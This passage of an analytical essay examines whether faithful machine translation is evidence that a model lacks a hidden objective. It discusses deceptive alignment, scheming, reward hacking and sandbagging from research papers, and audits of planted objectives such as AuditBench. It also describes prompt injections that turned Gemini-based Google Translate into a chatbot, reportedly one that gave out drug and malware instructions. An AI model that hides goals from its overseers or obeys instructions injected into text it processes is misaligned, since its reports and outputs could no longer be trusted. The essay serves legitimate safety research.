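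A disposition can also leave no sign that the lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The lens detected words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began answering ordinary coding requests, but not on prompts unrelated to code. The model presumably still had the disposition to cheat when it was asked about other subjects.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can hold an unrelated goal in mind while translating. Translation is harder than copying a sentence and seems to use much of the same internal machinery that the lens reads. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token from Sonnet 4.5, it translated much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In a separate test, a model could hold two concepts at once but had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another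 concept. A goal that involved elaborate planning might therefore interfere with translation, although a slight preference for certain words wouldn't need active thought.

The experiments also don't settle whether the models have experiences, which matters on Strawson's view of desire. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, says the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

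### How far the reply succeeds

Information theory allows many different internal states to lie behind the same text. Imagine 1,024 models that differ only in which of 1,024 companies they favour, and let Z be the preference of one picked at random. Identifying Z takes 10 bits. If T is now the text the chosen model writes from the source S, then

I(Z; T | S) ≤ H(T | S)

Suppose a set of models has 1,024 different preferences among them. The text's dependence on the preference, measured in bits, can't exceed the text's entropy across these models. If they all have to write the same translation, both quantities are zero, even though the 1,024 preferences still differ. If the source leaves one choice between two wordings, the preference can account for at most 1 bit of the text. Low entropy therefore limits how much the output can depend on a preference, but not how many preferences a model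 might have.

The reply therefore shows that a lack of slack in the output doesn't mean a model has no preferences. The model could have a preference that would affect its translation of a different source text. But if no input or decoding method could make the preference affect the output, the working definition would no longer count it as one. This leaves open whether training is likely to produce such a state or remove it.

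The reply doesn't refute the expression claim, because even a strong preference can't affect the output when only one text is possible. But the reason only one text is possible matters. Software that accepts only one approved translation blocks even a preference that outweighs the model's commitment to accuracy. If the model keeps to that translation only because it puts accuracy first, the limit lasts only as long as that priority does, just as a super-spartan who gave up the ideology could scream the same day.

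## Why accurate translation does not show that a goal is absent

A translation model could have a preference that none of its translations has revealed, though that doesn't make such a preference likely. Whether finding thousands of its translations accurate justifies ruling one out depends on how many different models would have translated the same texts accurately, and on how often training produces a model with a hidden objective.

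### Different networks with the same translations

Suppose a developer trains a translation system twice on the same corpus, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Both systems get the same score on text held back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such systems can behave very differently on other kinds of input. They compare the problem to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. They call this underspecification, but underdetermination is a clearer name here because "underspecification" already describes a source that omits a person's gender.

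A held-out test shows only how well a model performs on average on more text of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues therefore used stress tests, which are inputs designed to expose a particular habit. One type changes a single detail of the input and checks how the output changes, as the WinoMT pairs do with a pronoun. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, choices such as the random seed left the ordinary score unchanged but altered the stress test results. Harder tests alone would not explain this, because the twins' results differed from each other instead of all falling by the same amount.

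Two networks can respond the same way to every input and still work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example, using a small network with feedback between its units and a chain without feedback. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks produce the same results with the same probabilities, so no number of these trials can distinguish them. But if the experimenter also records one unit in the middle, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 for the right network.

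He and colleagues prove a general limit. To establish a claim about a network's mechanism with an error probability of at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least

trials = log(1/α) / D*

D* is the information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, the experimenter can't establish the claim at all.

They also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' ability to interpret ambiguous words developed in much the same way during training, but the components that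 mattered most were in different layers.

These internal differences needn't have anything to do with goals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) that have different structures but could replace one another. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 more language models with new seeds and found that training generally went very similarly, apart from some outlier runs. Accurate output doesn't show which mechanism produced it, but we can't infer from this that many of the possible mechanisms contain a hidden objective.

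The outputs of such twins can also differ more on some words than on others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that models trained with different seeds agreed sooner and more reliably on common and grammatical words than on rare words and words with specific content. A preference about a manufacturer would mostly affect words with specific content, such as "faulty". However, the models in the study had no source text to follow, and a source would bring their predictions closer together.

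Looking inside a network doesn't always settle the question either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough to try every possible explanation. Many different parts of it reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part had several consistent interpretations. The network also matched two different algorithms perfectly by the usual standard. Full descriptions of their two networks were what let He and colleagues tell them apart so quickly. An auditor who finds an interpretation that includes a hidden objective would still have to show that no innocent interpretation fits equally well.

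### A model with a reason to translate well

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider networks that search among possible outputs for the one that best serves an internal objective. They call this the mesa-objective and the criterion used in training the base objective. If such a network always finds its best option, training chooses its weights θ as follows:

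θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the network's behaviour, and argmax means the choice that gives the highest value. The base objective O_base scores only the behaviour, so the mesa-objective O_mesa affects training only through the behaviour it produces.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If nothing else can turn on the lamp, a system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is light will both press the button as often as they can. Both will therefore get the same score in training that scores their behaviour.

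They then describe a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal performs its assigned task well because it expects training to modify it otherwise. In their example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will give it the goal of reaching A, so it will reach B only once in total. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three.

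Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this:

- The model's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights.
- The model can represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end.

When the English report states that the device caught fire, an honest translator and a strategic one that favours the manufacturer both write one of the eight accurate French sentences during training. The strategic translator waits until after deployment to write that the device "grew warm". Low-entropy targets make this easy because both translators can tell from the source what to write. A strategic chatbot would have to guess what its raters liked and might guess wrong. If a source has only one likely translation, both translators give that translation nearly all their probability, so D* is close to zero for anyone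 who sees only their translations of such sentences.

A dedicated translation system doesn't obviously meet any of the three conditions. It translates one text at a time, and nothing in the task requires it to care about later texts or know that it is in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a subjective probability of about 25 percent that an advanced model would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power. But the model he describes is coherently goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. His figure doesn't carry over to a system that only translates.

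Accurate translations are weak evidence that a model has no goal of favoring the manufacturer, even if the model isn't strategically hiding one. A model with that goal can look honest because it gives accuracy a higher priority, even if it has no information about its training.

### Would training create such a goal?

One argument for the formation claim is that a preference about companies would seldom reduce the loss. Another is that training gives a translation model no incentive to plan ahead. Carlsmith defines an "incentivized episode" as the period after an action within which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. For a system that learns from reference translations, that period ends with the text. However, Carlsmith points out that training on short episodes can still produce longer-term goals. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins over ten minutes might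 acquire the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, and it could do equally well in training with that goal.

A preference that requires reasoning also uses some of the model's capacity. Hubinger and colleagues expect restricted tasks to make internal optimisers less likely, and suggest dividing work among separate services, as Drexler proposes, as one way to restrict them. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour ready-made rules over an internal search. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning is greater than any advantage of its simpler goal, although he concedes that both might be negligible compared with other influences on training.

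Against the formation claim, training changes only what affects the loss. If a group of weights makes no difference to any token probability on the training text, then

∂L/∂w = 0

for each of those weights w. The loss gives training no reason to build what these weights contain, but no reason to remove it either. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a deceptive model. Once its own objective has become largely irrelevant to its outputs, little acts on that objective except random drift and any penalty on complexity.

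Developers often use such a penalty, called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. But it may work slowly. If each update shrinks an idle weight by one part in a million, the weight will still have about 90 percent of its original size after 100,000 updates.

Idle structure seems to be common. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed parts of networks. These studies suggest that only a fraction of the neurons and connections are critical to performance. But idle connections would become a preference only if something organised them into a state that favours one company, and the loss doesn't do that.

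Learning to predict people might give a model goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour could require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives", which a model could then reuse. Human translators have motives, and a translation model learns partly to predict their choices. But in the European Parliament measurements, the source text accounts for about two thirds of the bits, so a model has less to learn about human choices from translation than from writing stories or replying to people.

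The remaining objection depends on training slack. Carlsmith compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm whose employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes bring in money. With a lot of slack, training could preserve a model that used some of its capacity for something other than translating. Carlsmith's impression is that training on next-word prediction leaves less slack than later training with rewards. That favours the formation claim for a system that has only learned to predict reference translations.

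Training slack is easy to confuse with two other kinds of freedom.

| Kind of freedom | Source of the freedom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training slack | Developers keep a model that falls short of the best possible score | A model loses 0.0012 bits at one word and stays in use |
| Output slack | A reader, metric or reward treats several texts alike | A reader accepts both "faulty" and "imperfect" |
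| Missing tests | Training never includes an input that would reveal the difference | The corpus contains no reports about the manufacturer |

A model can have output slack without any training slack when the reward gives every good translation full marks. The reverse can happen when software delivers only an approved translation, but the model behind it keeps unused structure that slightly lowers its score.

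Carlsmith illustrates the missing tests with another example about gold. If the only gold objects in training are coins, a model that wants gold things will score as well as one that wants gold coins, no matter how strictly training selects for the highest score. Their scores would differ only if training included other gold objects, such as gold cupcakes.

Slack also doesn't make any particular goal more likely. Carlsmith treats it as a source of uncertainty about what training will produce, and warns against relying on it to give models the goals developers want. By the same reasoning, slack might allow a preference for one manufacturer but wouldn't make it likely.

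It is plausible that training a dedicated translation system would not give it a hidden objective, because the training contains little that would create one. There is less reason to think that training would remove an objective the system already had. If a preference came from deliberate tampering or from another model's translations in the corpus, further training on accurate translations might leave it in place.

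### Looking for objectives that someone planted

An auditing game tests how well people can find a model's hidden objective. One group trains a model to have such an objective, and other groups try to discover it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with the model they had trained to cater to supposed biases in reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

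Auditors had more trouble with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors in a later game could not identify the sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes that game, says several methods looked promising, including some that read internal states. But the researchers tried these methods only after they knew which models were sandbagging, so the results aren't strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. The game also had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a success rate.

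AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat the search, so it can report success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They installed each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

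The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
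| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the auditor begins and the model finishes | No | 51.6% |
| Steering internal states towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a helper model wrote the prompts. Tools for examining the models' internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Across all the tools, success was only 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

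An internal clue helps only if the auditor can interpret it. One tool showed features related to competitive programming in a model that wrote answers to pass specific tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. With the help of internal features about regulation, the auditor found another model's bias against AI laws in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Two of the methods that used a helper model found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs without reading any internals.

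The model that flattered Anthropic researchers would be hard to find with routine accuracy checks, because it behaved normally with everyone else. Tools for inspecting the model's internals didn't help the auditor either. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the auditor to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

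*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports clearer internal evidence. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and found internal features whose strongest examples named the dessert. But they picked out these features by comparing conversations in which the model was already promoting the dessert with ordinary conversations. An auditor with only faithful translations would have no examples of the model promoting anything to use in such a comparison.

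None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench concerns translation, and nobody seems to have published an audit of whether a model with a planted objective translates differently. Researchers could test this fairly simply by having the model that favours Russia and the original Llama translate the same political speeches, then asking judges to compare accuracy and wording without knowing which model wrote each translation. If accurate translation shows that a goal is absent, the altered model should translate less accurately than the original. If it doesn't, its accuracy can't be evidence that it has no hidden objective, since the researchers know it has one.

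Results with planted objectives may not apply to those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that audit results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that it is unclear whether these results carry over to naturally occurring behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that narrow training makes their models easier to audit.

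### How much a faithful translation proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on the odds that a model has a hidden objective. Let G mean that it has one, and let E be the observation that a sample of its translations is faithful. Then

P(G | E) / P(not G | E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not G)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the observation hardly changes the odds.

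Suppose the probability of a hidden objective is 10 percent before any checks, so the odds are 1 to 9. A checker reads 1,000 translations, and an honest model has a 95 percent chance of passing, because it may make an innocent mistake. Suppose also that 2 percent of models with a hidden objective are clumsy enough to fail every time, while the other 98 percent translate ordinary text exactly as an honest model would. Then

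P(E | G) = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

The likelihood ratio is 0.931 / 0.95 = 0.98, and the new odds are 0.98 to 9. The probability of a hidden objective has fallen from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

A second sample of 1,000 accurate translations wouldn't make a hidden goal any less likely. The first sample has already ruled out the models that pursue such a goal clumsily, and the rest are as likely as an honest model to pass again. Additional translations are useful only if they include a kind of text on which the remaining models would behave differently from an honest one.

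The result depends on the assumed 2 percent. If half of the models with a hidden objective were clumsy, passing would reduce the probability to 5.3 percent. Faithful translation is therefore good evidence against objectives that would distort many sentences, but poor evidence against those that would affect only rare sentences or choices between equally accurate wordings.

The same calculation applies to an audit that finds nothing. This example uses the AuditBench rates and also assumes that the auditor never raises a false alarm.

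| Observation | Probability with a hidden objective | Probability without one | Updated from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sample, 2% clumsy | 0.931 | 0.95 | 9.8% |
| Faithful sample, 50% clumsy | 0.475 | 0.95 | 5.3% |
| Audit finds nothing, 22.2% detection rate | 0.778 | 1 | 8.0% |
| Audit finds nothing, 58.0% detection rate | 0.420 | 1 | 4.5% |

The two audit rows are probably too optimistic. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. The auditor also had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

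The starting probability matters more than any of these observations. Someone who accepts the formation claim for a dedicated system might start at 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent. The faithful sample would lower that only to 0.098 percent, assuming 2 percent of models with the goal are clumsy. Nearly all of that person's confidence that the goal is absent would come from knowing how the developers trained the system.

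## Whether general-purpose language models keep the constraint when they translate

The argument that a system has no hidden objective is strongest when the system was trained only to translate, but few leading systems are now like that. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most teams in that year's contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used large language models, usually fine-tuned ones. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and came out ahead in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15.

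### Two ways of arriving at a translation

A dedicated translation system can in principle output any string of tokens, since it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. But its training data paired questions only with their translations, never with answers. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) translated test questions with mBART-50, a model fine-tuned for translation, because it had no tendency to answer them.

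A general-purpose model has seen questions followed by answers, jokes and refusals as well as translations. A prompt or further training makes translation the most likely continuation, but the other continuations are still there. Let Y be the text the model returns and K the task it carries out, such as translating or answering. If the text shows which task it was, then

H(Y | S) = H(K | S) + H(Y | S, K)

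The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the task, and the second is the uncertainty about the text once the task is known. The source keeps the second term low only while the model treats the source as text to translate.

Suppose a model translates 99 percent of the time and writes an open-ended answer the other 1 percent. A translation has 63 bits of entropy, the earlier estimate for an average sentence, and an open-ended answer has 200. The choice between the two adds 0.08 bits, so the total is 0.08 + 0.99 × 63 + 0.01 × 200, or about 64.5 bits. This is only 1.5 bits more than if the model always translated, although in 1 percent of cases the source no longer determines most of what the model writes.

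### Google Translate in February 2026

Google moved its translation service to Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. A Tumblr user then discovered that adding an instruction to the text could make the service answer a question instead of translating it. This is a prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction contained in text it should only process.

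Someone who repeated the tests on 7 February 2026 asked questions in Chinese and got answers in English. The service added two and two correctly, named Paris as the capital of France and described what happened in Beijing in 1989. It identified itself as a large language model trained by Google. It answered "yes" when asked if it longed to be loved and when asked if it thought it was conscious, though the second question worked only about half the time. When asked who it was in a way that allowed for uncertainty, it answered that it wasn't sure.

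Some people couldn't reproduce this, including some who got the English part of their text back unchanged. In one informal tally, about half of the attempts worked on desktop computers and none worked on phones. Google may have been serving different models to different devices. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reported that the problem affected only the Gemini-based Advanced mode, mostly with languages such as Chinese and Japanese, and that the older Classic mode still translated normally. Google had not commented publicly. The service's output also identified the model as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but The Decoder considered that unreliable, and the actual model is unknown.

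The tester suggested that the answers about consciousness showed how the model responds without a chatbot's training to deny having feelings. Commenters doubted that the answers expressed the model's own views. One thought the model was making up examples of what an answer might look like, since it denied speaking French and described its hair with a placeholder for the colour. Another pointed out that conscious people wrote the training text, so a model trained on it will tend to claim consciousness too. The model also said it believed in "Lord Ganesha" but not in "Ganesha", and its answer about Christianity changed with the spacing of the text. These answers were too unstable to show a preference, which has to be a stable internal state.

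The case is better evidence about the constraint. A question in Chinese has a fairly small range of meanings in English, and "yes" isn't one of them. Yet "yes" is also a low-entropy output, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The model's output no longer depended on the source, and that could have happened without its outputs becoming any more varied. Whoever wrote the added instruction controlled the output, so this isn't a model acting on a preference of its own. But the case shows that a translation service built on a general-purpose model can produce much more than translations. The Decoder reports that another user got the service to write instructions for making drugs and malware.

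### How often models answer instead of translating

Sun and Miceli-Barone had studied this failure two years earlier. They took 817 factual questions, put an instruction to answer the question before each one, and asked models from six families to translate the result. To tell translations from answers, they counted outputs ending in a question mark, because BLEU scores were unreliable. In one of their examples, a good translation scored 23 because its wording differed from the reference, while an answer that repeated most of the question's words scored 39.

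Larger models were sometimes worse. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated English into German or French, success peaked at medium sizes and then dropped sharply. Two later OpenAI models as large as the largest of these reversed the trend. In the Llama 2 chat models, success fell and then rose again with size. The base Llama 2 models got worse with size when given only an instruction, but including a single example translation in the prompt prevented this.

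Models also failed more often when the source was in English, their strongest language. Averaged over all models, 63 percent of translations from German into English ended in a question mark despite the added instruction, compared with 49 percent from English into German. Without the instruction, the figures were 90 and 73 percent. These figures are mainly of historical interest because all the models are now obsolete and some question marks were missing because the output was unrelated.

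In a follow-up paper, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested the systems in WMT's 2024 contest. A judge model classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

| Type of system | Plain questions translated | Translated despite an added instruction | Answered because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 92% | 48% | 46% |
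| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 93% | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial online services | 91% | 76% | 14% |
| Other and unknown architectures | 62% | 40% | 22% |

The judge also labelled 6 or 7 percent of outputs as answers when there was no added instruction, so small differences mean little. The last row is hard to interpret because it mixes encoder–decoder systems with ones of unknown design, and many of them translated poorly even without interference. Fine-tuning for translation clearly helped against this form of attack. It helped less when the input imitated a finished translation followed by a new task. In that case, general-purpose models translated 44 percent of the questions and fine-tuned models translated 52 percent.

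### Freer wording, refusals and additions

A general-purpose model can depart from the source without being attacked. One common departure is freer wording, which a user may have asked for. WMT (2026) included formality, glossaries, file formats and expressive style in its translation task and counted a failure to follow such instructions as an error. The set of valid translations therefore depends on the request as well as the source. It grows when the user asks for a loose adaptation and shrinks when they ask for formal language.

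Standards also differ when the source is informal. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the guidelines that human translators followed for four collections of social media text. Translators were to remove stretched-out words such as "goooaaal" under one set of guidelines, and to use an equivalent in the target language under the other three. The strictest and loosest sets agreed on only 5 of 12 points, so a translation that one client would accept could be wrong for another.

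Models sometimes add wording that neither the source nor the user calls for. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, gives an example from the earlier Hy-MT2. An English advertisement described a dietary supplement as a "powerful pairing" of two ingredients, and Hy-MT2's Chinese version added that the pairing was outstandingly effective and perfect. An investigator who saw only this translation might suspect that the model favoured the manufacturer, although it may only have been imitating the usual style of advertisements. A competent judge would reject the additions, but a customer who reads only Chinese would probably accept them.

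Developers train general-purpose models to avoid harmful text, which can make them refuse to translate it. On a standard test set, *MultiSlav* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55 percent of translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12 percent, all on subjects such as drugs, explosives or sexual content. A sentence about an exploding apartment came out correctly in Polish, but the safety filter blocked it in Czech. These models can therefore withhold a translation, which a dedicated translation system normally cannot do. Refusing is a poor way to pursue a hidden objective, however, because the user can usually see a refusal and try another service.

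Softened language is harder to spot, because a reader who can't see the original has little reason to question it. Nishimwe and colleagues use "censoring" to mean replacing offensive or upsetting words with milder ones. In one example, a figurative remark about killing oneself after a boring match becomes one about harming oneself. None of the four sets of human guidelines called for this, but the researchers expected to find it in machine translations. Developers openly train models to avoid offensive text, but censoring shows how training for one purpose could change translations made for another.

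Some evidence suggests that softening isn't a general problem. *Omnilingual MT* reports that two translation models and two comparison systems, one of them the general-purpose Gemma 3, reliably preserved the source's level of toxicity. However, the test looked for translations more toxic than their sources, so it wouldn't have detected ones that were too mild.

General-purpose models may also add comments. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) found that models such as Gemma 3 27B put explanatory text next to their translations, which distorted their scores. *ChiKhaPo* (2025) describes models that often gave background on a sentence's subject instead of translating the sentence, so the researchers had to rewrite their prompts. Comments give a model another way to act on its preferences, because the source doesn't determine their content. A model that translated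 the report of the battery fire perfectly could still add a note that such fires are rare.

### Reasoning text and tools

Many general-purpose models can write reasoning text before answering, and the evidence on whether this improves translation has changed quickly. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) allowed models up to 3,500 tokens of reasoning and found little difference in ten translation directions. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) found that literary translation improved with up to about 300 tokens of reasoning when the text was of the kind the models had trained on, but quality tended to fall on other text. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered quality in nine language pairs, except in one model's translations involving Farsi.

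Later results are more favourable. *M-GATE* (2026) reports an improvement in all 27 of its comparisons. In *Hy-MT3*, reasoning raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 84.3 to 94.1, but that model was also one of the two judges. On a second metric with a different judge, the score rose less, from 79.0 to 82.7. The studies may disagree because of the models, the metrics or both.

If the reader sees only the final translation, reasoning text doesn't widen the valid set or the tolerance. The source still limits how much a preference can affect the translation. But a model could use reasoning to recognise a rare sentence in which a small change would matter, or to plan wording that readers wouldn't question. A developer who keeps and reads the reasoning text can also find problems. In one case in *Exposing the Cracks* (2025), a model translating a French idiom wrote that a supplied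 hint contradicted the idiom's real meaning, then used the hint anyway because the instructions required it. Such text isn't always a reliable record, as the experiment with bets on giraffe spots showed.

Tools change the limit itself. If a translation model can also search the web, send messages or edit files, its behaviour includes a series of actions A as well as the translation T. The limit on how much this behaviour can depend on a preference Z is then

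I(Z; T, A | S) ≤ H(T | S) + H(A | S, T)

A perfectly accurate translation makes the first term on the right small but doesn't change the second. A model could translate a contract faithfully and then send it to a competitor. Premise 4, that a model can act on a preference only by choosing among acceptable texts, is false for a model that can do this.

Even when a model has no tools, other software may act on its output. *Hy-MT3* describes a toolchain that puts translations straight into games, where one broken formatting tag can make the game fail. The effects of such a translation depend on whether both the software and a reader would accept it.

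| Departure | What it widens |
|---|---|
| Freer wording | The valid set, if the user asks for adaptation; otherwise it uses the reader's tolerance |
| Refusal | The channels of action, by letting the model withhold a text |
| Softening | Neither the valid set nor the channels; it uses the tolerance of readers who can't check |
| Added comments | The channels of action |
| Reasoning text | Nothing directly, if nobody acts on it |
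| Tools | The channels of action |

### Less variety without a tighter limit

General-purpose models that follow instructions can seem more constrained than they are, because they often give much the same translation each time. Part of the reason is the way developers train them with rewards. If developers reward good outputs and penalise departures from an earlier version of the model, the best possible new probabilities are

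q(t) ∝ q₀(t) × exp(R(t) / β)

Here q₀ gives the earlier probabilities, R(t) is the reward for translation t, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model chose "imperfect" 55 percent of the time and "faulty" 45 percent, and the raters preferred "imperfect", giving it 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.05, the odds of "imperfect" increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises to 90 percent. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.99 to 0.47 bits.

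The customer reading the translation would still accept either word. If the raters had slightly preferred "faulty", training would have given it a probability of 86 percent, and the output would again have been less varied than before. Output entropy is low here because of the raters' taste, and nothing in the source text requires it to be.

Developers can add variety back and then let another model choose. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry in which a language model produced candidates one after another, each time with a prompt asking for refinement. The paper cites evidence that this works better than independent sampling. Other language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for a winner. If ten candidates were equally good, the vote would determine log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits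 per passage. The judges' preferences could therefore affect the result even if the translating model had none.

### Training a model mainly to translate

Further training on translation can make a general-purpose model behave more like a dedicated translation system. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that this training reduced refusals of toxic text in every language tested. In the 2024 contest, it cut the share of questions answered from 46 to 26 percent. Similarly, *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that training models on single tasks outside translation lowered the success of injected instructions by up to 90 percent relative to GPT-3.5, but didn't eliminate them.

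This training also removes abilities that users want. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Spanish and English sentence pairs. Its average score on general benchmarks fell by 11.0 points, and it became worse at following instructions about formality and grammatical gender. They then tried Elastic Weight Consolidation, which adds a penalty to the translation loss:

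loss = L + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L is the translation loss, θᵢ is a weight during the new training, and θᵢ* is its value before that training. Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the general score fell by only 1.7 points, but control of formality and gender remained almost as poor as with ordinary fine-tuning.

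A model can thus become less responsive to translation instructions while keeping most of its general ability. Mixing in examples that asked for a particular formality or gender preserved the model's response to those requests, but the improvement didn't carry over to differently worded prompts for the same task. This matters for the formation claim because a lack of unwanted behaviour in translation doesn't show that training removed what the model learned earlier. A preference learned in general training might also survive, though Scholz and colleagues didn't test for one.

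Many developers are trying to keep translation models flexible. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that training only on paired texts removed abilities valuable for translation, while adding text in a single language preserved them. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter translation model that its developers trained to follow instructions, partly by having it learn from a model that follows them better. A judge model gave it 4.49 out of 5 for following instructions and 4.71 for translation quality. Its developers want a system that obeys the user's instructions about a translation but ignores instructions inside the source, even though the two may look similar.

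The newest figures come from the Hunyuan team, which compared its second and third generations of translation models on 5,000 samples from real use.

| Samples with at least one such problem | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Wrong terminology | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% |

*Hy-MT3* says the newer model follows instructions better mainly because it no longer completes or extends the source on its own and because it handles formats and tags better. Both generations are translation models, so the comparison shows that translation training alone doesn't remove additions, but better training can remove most of them. About 275 of the 5,000 samples still contained an omission or addition. Tencent's own team also designed the scoring system, which agreed with an expert-revised standard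 on 59.9 percent of translation pairs, compared with an average of 54.7 percent for ten human annotators.

### Filtering the output and comparing systems

Developers can also restrict what reaches the user. *Tower+* (2025) prompted general-purpose models to return only the translation. Models can ignore a prompt, so Nishimwe and colleagues also used software to extract the translation from wordy output and identify refusals. Deleting comments, hiding the reasoning text and withholding tools would remove most of the extra ways a model could act, but it could still choose "imperfect" instead of "faulty".

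A dedicated translation system can check a general-purpose model's output by measuring, in bits, how improbable each token is under the dedicated system. The total for a whole output can mislead. If the general-purpose model answered a question with "yes" instead of translating it, the total might be 30 bits, less than the 63 bits of an average sentence. But "yes" and the end marker are only two tokens, so the average is 15 bits per token, far more than for ordinary translations. An altered dose could also produce a high value at its own token, even in a long sentence. Choosing either "faulty" or "imperfect" would add about one bit, so the check wouldn't reveal a preference between them.

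This check would also flag good translations to which the dedicated system assigns a low probability. In the tests by Nishimwe and colleagues, two general-purpose models scored higher than the dedicated NLLB system on three of the four collections of informal text. A developer who rejected every flagged translation would lose some of that advantage.

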